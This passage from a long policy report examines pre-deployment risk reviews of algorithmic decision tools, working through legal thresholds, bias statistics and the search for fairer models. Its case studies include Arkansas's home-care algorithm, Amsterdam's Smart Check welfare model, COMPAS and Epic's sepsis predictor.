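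Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using when the rules took effect in January 2026. They must then report to the state's privacy agency that they did, but they have to submit the full assessment only if an authority asks for it. Under separate requirements that start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's Act, businesses must notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out.

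Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes California's and Colorado's thresholds as "vastly different". California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if the recruiter understands the score, considers it with other information and has the authority to decide otherwise. The same tool could still be covered in Colorado, where it only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. So although California requires a more thorough check, it requires it for fewer tools.

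American banks were checking their models before any of these laws existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance, SR 11-7, which defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's developers examine its design, test its results against actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. These reviewers needed enough expertise and influence to get a model changed. SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but bank examiners relied on it, so banks set up whole departments to carry it out.

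In April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that is not binding. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. These systems are the hardest to explain. The guidance still covers a bank's conventional credit score, but not a language model that reads loan applications and recommends a decision.

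Even the older guidance was mostly meant to protect the bank. A model can predict defaults accurately and pass validation while putting an ethnic group at an unjustified disadvantage. The health programme's model similarly passed a test of how well it predicted costs. Lenders that check for such disadvantages have done so mainly because of discrimination law, and the federal government has now removed the effects test from its credit rules.

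### Is liability afterwards enough?

Colorado's change raises the old legal question of whether a government should make organisations take precautions before they act, or let them act freely and make them pay for any harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell set out the main considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well if companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because courts only deal with cases where something went wrong. Regulation works better if the people harmed are unlikely to sue, or if the company could not pay for all the harm.

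Opponents of pre-deployment duties emphasise the costs. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of the cost of even the reduced requirements. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that this promise did not bind the office and that its terms were undefined.

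The EU's experience supports part of this argument. Its legislators conceded that compliance was a heavier burden than they had expected, and the standards organisations took more than three years to publish one standard. A slow process also delays good systems. If a hospital wanted to replace a biased model with a fairer one, a long review would keep the biased one in use.

The argument for requiring checks before deployment is that much of the harm never reaches a court. Patients whom the American health programme overlooked had no reason to suspect a score was responsible. In Michigan the accused did know, but only about a fifth of them were eligible for payment, and they waited years for it. A company that expects to pay for only a small part of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it.

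In the hiring example, if the whole nine-point gap were unjustified, the tool would wrongly hold back 360 of the 4,000 older applicants each year. Suppose they lose an average of $2,000 each, or $720,000 in total, and a $20,000 check would have found the fault. If only five of them sue and each wins $2,000, the employer pays $10,000, which is $10,000 less than the check would have cost.

But a law that requires the check also applies to employers whose tools are fine. Thirty-six checks cost $720,000, so the law prevents more harm than it costs only if more than one tool in 36 has such a fault. If the checks find just half of the faults, the threshold rises to one in 18. The dispute is therefore partly about how common serious faults are and how reliably a review finds them, neither of which anybody has measured well.

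By this reasoning, Colorado's 2026 Act improves the liability rules in some respects. A rejected applicant will learn that a tool influenced the decision, which applicants in cases like *Mobley v. Workday* have struggled to establish. Deployers must keep records for three years. Courts will divide fault for unlawful discrimination between the vendor and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Complying with the Act is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

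However, the Act does not give applicants the information they would need most, which is how much more often the tool advanced younger applicants. Each of the 3,160 older people rejected in the example would receive a letter about only their own case. Under the 2024 Act, the employer would have had to assess the risk of such a gap every year, although it could have kept the assessment from the public. The new Act relies on lawsuits to uncover the gap, but applicants would have no reason to sue unless they already suspected it.

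A limited duty to calculate selection rates and report them to the attorney general would fill most of this gap and cost much less than a full impact assessment. New York's experience suggests that an authority would also have to check who has complied, which is hard to do with staff time equal to 0.4 of an employee.

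## How is a risk review carried out, and what can it find?

American lenders have the longest experience of reviewing models for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how these reviews are done. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Many said these teams first sort models by risk, so they review a model that decides who gets a loan much more deeply than one that barely affects customers.

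A thorough review of a high-risk model could follow the eight steps below. The order matters, because reviewers learn little from even a careful comparison of groups if the model is predicting the wrong thing.

| Step | Who should do it | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the decision and its legal basis | The manager who wants the tool, with a lawyer | Does a low score reject people or only move them down the list? |
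| List who could be harmed | The same manager, with recruiters and job seekers | Who loses out if the tool penalises career gaps? |
| Check the data and the target | Data scientists who did not build the tool, with people who know the job | Does "went forward" mean "can do the job"? |
| Validate on similar people | The same data scientists | Does the score predict performance at this employer? |
| Compare groups | The same data scientists, with a lawyer | Does the tool select older applicants less often? |
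| Test unusual inputs | Testers and recruiters | What happens to a résumé without dates? |
| Run the tool silently | Recruiters and data scientists | Where do the tool and the recruiters disagree? |
| Decide, and record why | A senior manager who is answerable for the result | Launch, change or stop? |

### From the decision to the data

Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, advise organisations to ask whether they should use AI for a decision before asking how. They also warn that managers may not be used to stating goals precisely enough. Employees can fill the gaps in a vague instruction with common sense, but a model is optimised only for the objective its developers gave it. The lawyer's task is to establish what the law allows the organisation to consider. Writing down those limits might have led the Dutch benefits office to ask why its model used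 citizenship instead of lawful residence.

For the second step, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends discussing who the system could harm and how, then deciding how to watch for each kind of harm. The discussion needs no technical knowledge and should include people the system will affect. For example, someone who has returned to work after caring for a parent will see the problem with penalising career gaps sooner than most engineers.

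Reviewers then check each feature. At many lenders, they ask whether it has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and test whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic such as race. Some lenders keep a red list of banned features, a yellow list of features that need more analysis and a green list of features they can easily defend. In the hiring tool, the age of an applicant's degree should be on the red or yellow list. Reviewers can also try to predict applicants' ages from all the features together, since features that look harmless individually may reveal age in combination.

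The target and the forms that supply the data need the same scrutiny. The American health programme's target was cost, which it used as a stand-in for medical need. Richard Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the people who sued Idaho over its care budgets, told a US Senate committee that state staff had brainstormed the questions on one of the assessment forms and never validated them. Unreliable answers would have made the budgets unreliable even if the formula had been perfect.

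Data scientists validate a model by testing it on cases it was not trained on. These cases should resemble the people the model will score. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that many states pick a benefits tool that another state already uses, even though it was trained on that other state's records. An employer that relies on a vendor's general accuracy figures makes a similar mistake. Overall accuracy can also hide a problem in a small group. A model that is right about 92% of 9,000 people and only 60% of another 1,000 has an overall accuracy of 88.8%.

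### Comparing groups

Reviewers can compare selection rates before launch by running the tool on last year's applications. In the hiring example, the tool advances 21% of applicants aged 40 or over and 30% of younger ones, so the impact ratio is 21/30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. To meet it without changing the younger group's rate, the tool would have to advance 24% of older applicants, or 960 people instead of 840. Failing the rule is only a warning sign, since the employer may be able to justify the lower ratio, and an employer that meets the rule can still lose a lawsuit.

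With 10,000 applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many reviewers have far less data. Suppose they test the tool on 100 people from each age group, and it advances 30 of the younger people and 21 of the older. The overall rate is 25.5%, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.255 × 0.745 × 2/100), or about 6.2 percentage points. Dividing the nine-point gap by 6.2 gives a z-score of about 1.5. If age made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 14% of the time. Statisticians usually want that figure below 5%, which requires a z-score of at least 1.96, so most reviewers would attribute the gap to chance.

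They would be wrong, because in this example the gap is real. A test with 100 people per group would detect it only about three times in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.09²,

or about 365. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. This employer gets 365 older applicants in about five weeks. An employer with 400 applicants a year and the same age mix would need more than two years.

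Small samples also make the four-fifths rule unreliable. If a tool treated both age groups equally and advanced 26.4% of each, a test on 100 people per group would still put the older group below the 80% line about one time in six. With large samples, even small gaps become statistically significant. For example, with 6,000 younger and 4,000 older applicants, selection rates of 30% and 28% give a z-score of about 2.2, although the impact ratio is 0.93, well above the 0.8 line. It therefore makes sense to look at both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. Draft Colorado rules for insurers, described in MIT Sloan Management Review, did this by looking for differences in approval rates that were statistically significant and larger than five percentage points. The hiring tool would fail both parts of that test.

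Lenders often do not know their customers' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helped make this method standard. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms' tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex because firms thought this satisfied regulators. The law protects other groups too, so a lender with a respectable testing programme could still miss an age gap like the one in the hiring example.

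A review's findings also depend on the benchmark it uses. One lender compared its model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not make existing disparities worse. An employer using this approach could approve a tool that favours younger people simply because its recruiters had always done the same.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

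When reviewers find a disparity, the developers may be able to reduce it without making the model less accurate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that a prediction problem almost always has several solutions that perform equally well. Two models can each be wrong about 10% of people, but not the same people, and one may put a protected group at less of a disadvantage. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that developers can often build a large set of equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. A claimant in a disparate impact case could propose such a model as the required alternative.

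Most of the lenders' staff who discussed the search said they mainly removed one feature at a time, retrained the model and compared the results. The hiring tool's vendor could start by removing the age of the degree. Suppose the retrained tool advances 28% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. The total number advanced would still be 2,640, but the impact ratio would rise to 0.86. If the new tool predicts job performance about as well as the old one, the employer has little reason to keep the old one.

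Removing one feature works less well in a complex model, where other features can together supply the same information. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer worked. A few lenders search more thoroughly by training thousands of models with different design choices and picking the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best.

Lenders disagree internally about how much performance to give up for a fairer model. One interviewee described modellers whose original model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated borrowers who default from those who repay. They would reject an alternative that scored 0.49, a loss of 2%. But the same interviewee said firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5% in ordinary use before they retrain it. If a loss of that size is too small to matter for the bank's finances, it is hard to see why a 2% loss should rule out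 a fairer model.

A firm that finds no fairer model may also have to show that its search was adequate. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024) presents a method that either produces a less discriminatory model without compromising performance or certifies that none exists. The reliability of that certificate depends on the data and the performance measure used.

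### Unusual inputs and a silent run

Developers tend to test a system on the kinds of cases they had in mind when they built it. Testers should therefore try others, such as a scanned résumé, one in two columns, or one from an applicant who spent ten years in the army. A question's wording can also produce a misleading answer in a rare case. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded that a person who needed home care had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. When a system cannot handle a case, the safest response is usually to pass the case to a human without scoring it.

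In a silent run, the software scores real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores and decide as before. This tests the tool on live data feeds and current applicants without affecting anyone. The most useful cases to review are those where the tool and the staff disagree. For the hiring tool, experienced recruiters could assess a sample of these applications without knowing which the tool had preferred. Reviewers shouldn't assume that the original human decision was right, since poor human decisions may be the reason for buying the tool.

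A pilot, by contrast, uses the system for real decisions on a small scale. Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, recommends that states try benefits software in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Any errors could harm people in those counties, so it would be safer to complete a silent run first.

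### Testing a language model

A general-purpose language model can screen applicants, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions, so a general test of the model is weak evidence of how it will treat job applicants. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends auditing one use at a time, starting with the highest-stakes uses. Reviewers should test the exact model version, instructions and settings that the employer will use. A test with a simpler instruction might have missed the bias that Karvonen and Marks found.

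Since a language model may give different answers to the same question, reviewers should submit each résumé several times. If an applicant gets a "yes" in six runs out of ten, the result depends largely on chance, which is a problem whatever group the applicant belongs to. Ten runs on one résumé are still data on only one applicant, so reviewers should average each applicant's runs before testing whether a gap between groups is statistically significant.

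Paired testing shows whether a particular detail changes the result. Reviewers submit two copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, for example one typical of White Americans and one typical of Black Americans. Suppose that, of 500 résumés, the model accepts 158 under the first set of names and 142 under the second. Because the copies are otherwise identical, reviewers can ignore every pair in which both got the same answer. Say that leaves 40 pairs, and the model accepts only the first copy in 28 and only the second in 12. If names made no difference, the 40 should divide about evenly. The z-score is (28 − 12)/√40, or about 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 158 and 142 had come from two separate groups of 500 applicants, the same difference of 3.2 percentage points would give a z-score of only 1.1.

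Names reveal little about age, so testers of the hiring tool would have to change the graduation year instead. They would also need varied résumés, because the simple points-based version of the tool described earlier deducts the same 30 points for a career gap, an old degree or both. If every test résumé contained a career gap, changing the graduation year would not affect any score, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the tool ignored graduation year. When a model chooses between two résumés, testers should also swap their order, because Roy and colleagues found that order affected the choice.

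A model can pass a paired test and still have a low impact ratio. If it ignores names but penalises career gaps, changing the name will have no effect, yet groups with more career gaps will be selected less often. Reviewers therefore need to compare selection rates as well.

### Who reviews, and who decides

Developers want to see their model in use, and the managers who ordered it want the benefits. Caetano and colleagues say their discussions with risk and compliance staff made clear that organisations have incentives to underestimate a risk when it is uncertain. Many companies therefore divide risk management into three "lines of defence". The business unit runs the system and manages its risks, a separate risk and compliance team checks this work, and internal auditors report independently to the board.

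This separation can go too far, as it has at some lenders. Many lenders give demographic data only to the second team, because they fear that a developer who can see customers' race might illegally build it into the model. At some, developers could not see the results of the discrimination tests. One engineer said the second team would simply tell developers to change a model, and the developers "wouldn't know how to change it".

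Some lenders now let a model's developers also test it for disparities, but only after they have finished the best-performing version. Another lender gives developers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can use it to stop them working out the hidden data by trial and error. These arrangements seem better than barring developers from bias testing altogether, as long as someone independent repeats the tests and can stop the launch.

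Fair lending teams often lack that power. They advise, and an executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. A written record at least shows who made that choice and why. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to its effects on people and any later investigation. The hiring tool's records should include the impact ratio of 0.70, the alternatives the vendor tried and the reason for rejecting each one.

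Such a record could also help someone who sues the employer. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty to test can add legal risk. A firm that discovers a gap and launches anyway may look worse in court than one that never checked. But applicants would be no better off without the check, which is a good reason for legislators to make testing compulsory.

### Quality assurance and the Arkansas algorithm

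In quality assurance, testers first confirm that the organisation is running the version it approved. They then enter cases for which someone has worked out the correct answer by hand. They also check the data feeds for problems such as missing fields or a changed date format. They repeat these tests after every update, because a change to one part of a program can break another. If the system uses a supplier's language model, testers should rerun a fixed set of cases whenever the supplier changes the model.

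Arkansas did not catch basic errors of this kind in the software it used to allocate home care. Like Idaho, the state pays for home care through Medicaid, in this case for disabled and elderly people. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department began using an algorithm instead after it combined two older programmes in January 2016. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his care cut from 56 to 32 hours a week although his condition had not changed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who fought the change, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts.

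The algorithm was a set of fixed rules that fitted on about 20 pages. Lecher (2018) explains in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that it used about 60 of an assessor's answers to sort people into categories, each with its own number of hours. A federal lawsuit exposed the errors. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, asked Brant Fries, who had helped develop the algorithm, to work out the correct category for Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs. Fries went through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

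The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries reported that this had negatively affected about 19% of beneficiaries, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases reducing their hours. The vendor's president accepted that this was a mistake.

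One recalculation in court exposed a fault, so a few dozen test cases would probably have done so before launch, provided they included people with diabetes and cerebral palsy. A written specification of the intended version would have let the state check what the vendor had installed. But De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Appeals did not make up for the missing checks. At one point, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly on procedural grounds argued by De Liban's organisation.

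Quality assurance would not have solved every problem. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month, and the software may have been working exactly as designed. The state also decided how many hours each category received, and it ignored Fries's advice to phase in the changes or exempt existing beneficiaries. A risk review could have raised these issues, especially if the state had run the algorithm alongside the nurses without using its results and counted the people who would lose hours. De Liban found that the state had not projected the size of the cuts. Experts at the AI Now Institute's workshop thought that testing outputs at the start could have limited some of the harm in benefits cases like this one.

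A state court barred the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had failed to give proper notice of the change, not because of the coding errors. Arkansas moved to a new system in 2019. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports De Liban's estimate that about 30% of the people who had previously qualified lost their eligibility under the new system's assessment.

### Recent evidence that reviews work

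It is hard to measure how often reviews prevent harm, because a fault that a company fixes before launch rarely becomes public. The 2026 interviews with lenders show that regular reviews and searches for fairer models take place, and that examiners' visits motivate them more than lawsuits do. The interviews don't show how many faults the reviews found or how many borrowers benefited.

Experiments provide clearer evidence that the methods can work. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks used paired résumés to find bias in language models, then reduced it by adjusting the models' internal calculations. An employer with only online access to a supplier's model cannot make that repair, but it can run the same test and, if it finds bias, choose another model or stop using the tool.

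Serious problems in public benefits systems still come to light after launch. A 2026 KFF Health News investigation, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, found that Michigan's eligibility system had wrongly placed disabled people in plans with limited coverage or denied them coverage. At least 25 states have hired the consultancy Deloitte to build or run systems that control access to benefits, so a fault in shared software could affect people in several states.

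Nebraska recently adopted an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas algorithm. Almost 900 people with developmental disabilities have had their funding cut since then, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). The cuts alone do not prove that the tool is faulty. But Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026) reports that one man sued in May 2026 because the state had reduced his funding although his condition had not improved. In August, the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services announced in *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation* (2026) that a consultancy would spend four months evaluating how the state had introduced the tool.

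## What can testing before deployment not show?

Amsterdam took nearly all the precautions described so far before it let a model select real welfare applications for investigation. The city still abandoned the model after a few months of live use because it could not rule out discrimination. The case is now a standard example in arguments about what testing can achieve, and people draw opposite conclusions from it.

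### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists who obtained several versions of the model. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

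Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an interpretable model so that staff could see what had raised or lowered a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

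The city also asked for outside opinions. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop. It argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other inputs after hearing the criticism, but continued the project.

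The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it tested for bias by calculating what share of each group the model wrongly flagged, counting everyone in the group whether or not their application contained errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the first test, in which the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. When the city applied the same test to its caseworkers, it found that they more often wrongly flagged women and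 Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western nationality. If 300 of the Western group and 240 of the non-Western group were labelled as worth investigating, 54% of all cases have the label. To calculate a case's weight, a standard formula multiplies the group's share of all cases by the label's share, then divides by the share of cases that combine the two. For non-Western people with the label, that is 0.40 × 0.54 / 0.24 = 0.9, so each of these cases counts for slightly less than one. For Western people with the label, it is 0.60 × 0.54 / 0.30 = 1.08. The formula adjusts the cases without the label in the opposite direction. After weighting, 54% of each group have the label.

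After this correction, Smart Check wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. When the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, the bias reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

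Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and some of it may be chance. The model flagged 408 applications in the pilot. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, or 22% more women than men. That is 13.75% of the women and 11.25% of the men, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.125 × 0.875 × 2/800), or about 1.7 points, which gives a z-score of 1.5. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time. The real breakdown may have been different, but a pilot of this size can't measure a moderate bias precisely.

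Testing before deployment is even less able to measure bias against combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands produces 24 groups averaging 67 people.

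The final official evaluation was less definite than the headlines. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive. The platform also reports that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found instead that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the likelihood of finding an error barely changed. The pilot was badly designed to settle this because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' own selection, so the city had no manual results from the same months to compare with the model's.

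### Did the review fail?

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) presents Smart Check as a failure of the whole approach. Amnesty argues that nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so developers have to train models on substitutes, such as past findings of errors, that reflect earlier suspicion. Statistical corrections may spread the harm more evenly between groups but do not remove it. Amnesty wants governments to ban this kind of profiling in social security. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this view. Impact assessments and expert approvals did not prevent a pilot in which real applicants faced investigation by a model that may have been biased, a risk the Participation Council had specifically objected to.

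The pilot can also be seen as a success, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the result and stopped. By comparison, the Dutch childcare benefits model ran for more than six years. Rotterdam used its welfare model for about four, and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's earlier tests had also found a serious bias against migrants before the model affected anyone.

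The favourable reading of the city's decision to stop seems right, but the city could have taken less risk earlier. It had tested the original model without consequences for applicants, yet it apparently put the corrected version into live use without repeating that test on new applications. A second test might have revealed the reversal before investigators visited anyone's home.

The city also set a standard that neither a model nor its caseworkers could meet. Its project manager said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and no test can establish that. Amsterdam went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. A more useful standard would specify in advance how large a gap between groups is acceptable and what alternative the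 model has to outperform.

One alternative is to select applications for investigation at random. Amnesty International reports that a Dutch national committee on discrimination recommended this in 2026. Random selection treats groups equally by design, but if only 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 people investigated would not have committed fraud. Whether random selection is better than a more accurate but somewhat biased method is a political question.

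### Fairness measures that conflict

Amsterdam also had to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of bias for the original version of Smart Check, and the results were not all consistent.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
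| Share flagged among people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share wrongly flagged among people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, it was more likely to be wrong about those who were Dutch. The two measures conflict because the share of applicants worth investigating differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 47% for the Dutch applicants in these data and about 60% for the others.

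The mathematical version of this problem uses precision, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and misses 40% of the people in each group who made an error. In the first group, 300 people made an error, a base rate of 30%. The model finds 180 of them. Since these are 60% of the people it flags, it flags 300 in total, 120 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 120 out of the 700 people who made no error, or about 17%. In the second group, 100 people made an error. The model finds 60 of them and flags 100 people in total, 40 of them wrongly, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 900, or about 4%.

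Nothing about the model's design can change these two rates as long as the other numbers stay the same. The general formula is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate),

where p is the base rate. If the base rates differ, equal precision and equal miss rates force the false positive rates apart. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), with COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis, as the main example. The news organisation ProPublica had found in 2016 that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk compared with White defendants who did not. Its vendor replied that the scores meant the same for both groups, and ProPublica's own figures supported this: predictions of reoffending were right for 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants. Both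 descriptions were accurate.

The formula rules out equality on all of these measures at once, unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. But when some gap has to remain, a test can only show its size, and somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

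A smaller gap between groups can also mean that one group is worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied the standard reweighting formula to 3,000 simulated datasets for each combination of group size and base rate they tested. In one combination, a fifth of the people belonged to a minority with a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighting made the two groups' miss rates more equal, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. In medicine, that can mean patients who go without treatment. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have approved the change.

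Reviewers should report each group's error rates before and after a correction, including groups that the correction was not meant to help. In Amsterdam, reweighting by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some failures do not appear in testing because they are rare. Suppose testers run the tool in the hiring example on 300 résumés and see no serious failure, such as ignoring a person's whole work history because of an unusual layout. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, that still allows up to about 100 failures a year.

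The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If n tests produce no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000, the employer would need 30,000 tests without a failure, or three years' worth of applicants.

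Even this is optimistic, because the rule holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble those the tool will handle in use. Repeated runs on one résumé therefore don't count as separate cases. If only 30 of the 300 résumés come from former soldiers, the limit for former soldiers is about 10%, however well the tool handles everyone else.

A random sample could easily contain nobody with cerebral palsy, the condition the Arkansas software handled wrongly, so testers do better to choose difficult cases deliberately. But they can only target problems they have thought of, and the rule of three does not apply to cases chosen this way.

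### A new setting

Test results also describe only the population that supplied the data. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. In the earlier invented example, 5% of recipients were overpaid, and 70% of the people the model flagged had not been. If half of recipients had been overpaid, the same error rates would have made only 11% of its flags wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city's threshold was too low for real applicants, which would explain the extra investigations. Raising the threshold would have been easy but might not have removed the reversed bias.

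The best-known example of this problem is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, offered them the model. One measure of such a model is its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Epic's own documentation put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

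Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which explains part of the gap between their results.

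Epic has since changed the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that a new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and that Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own patients. The figures above therefore do not describe what hospitals use today.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) found a subtler fault in how people had tested the original model. Kamran and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.87 using predictions from a patient's entire stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital could have validated the model on its own patients and still missed this, unless it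 checked whether the alerts came early enough to be useful.

### Language models in tests and in use

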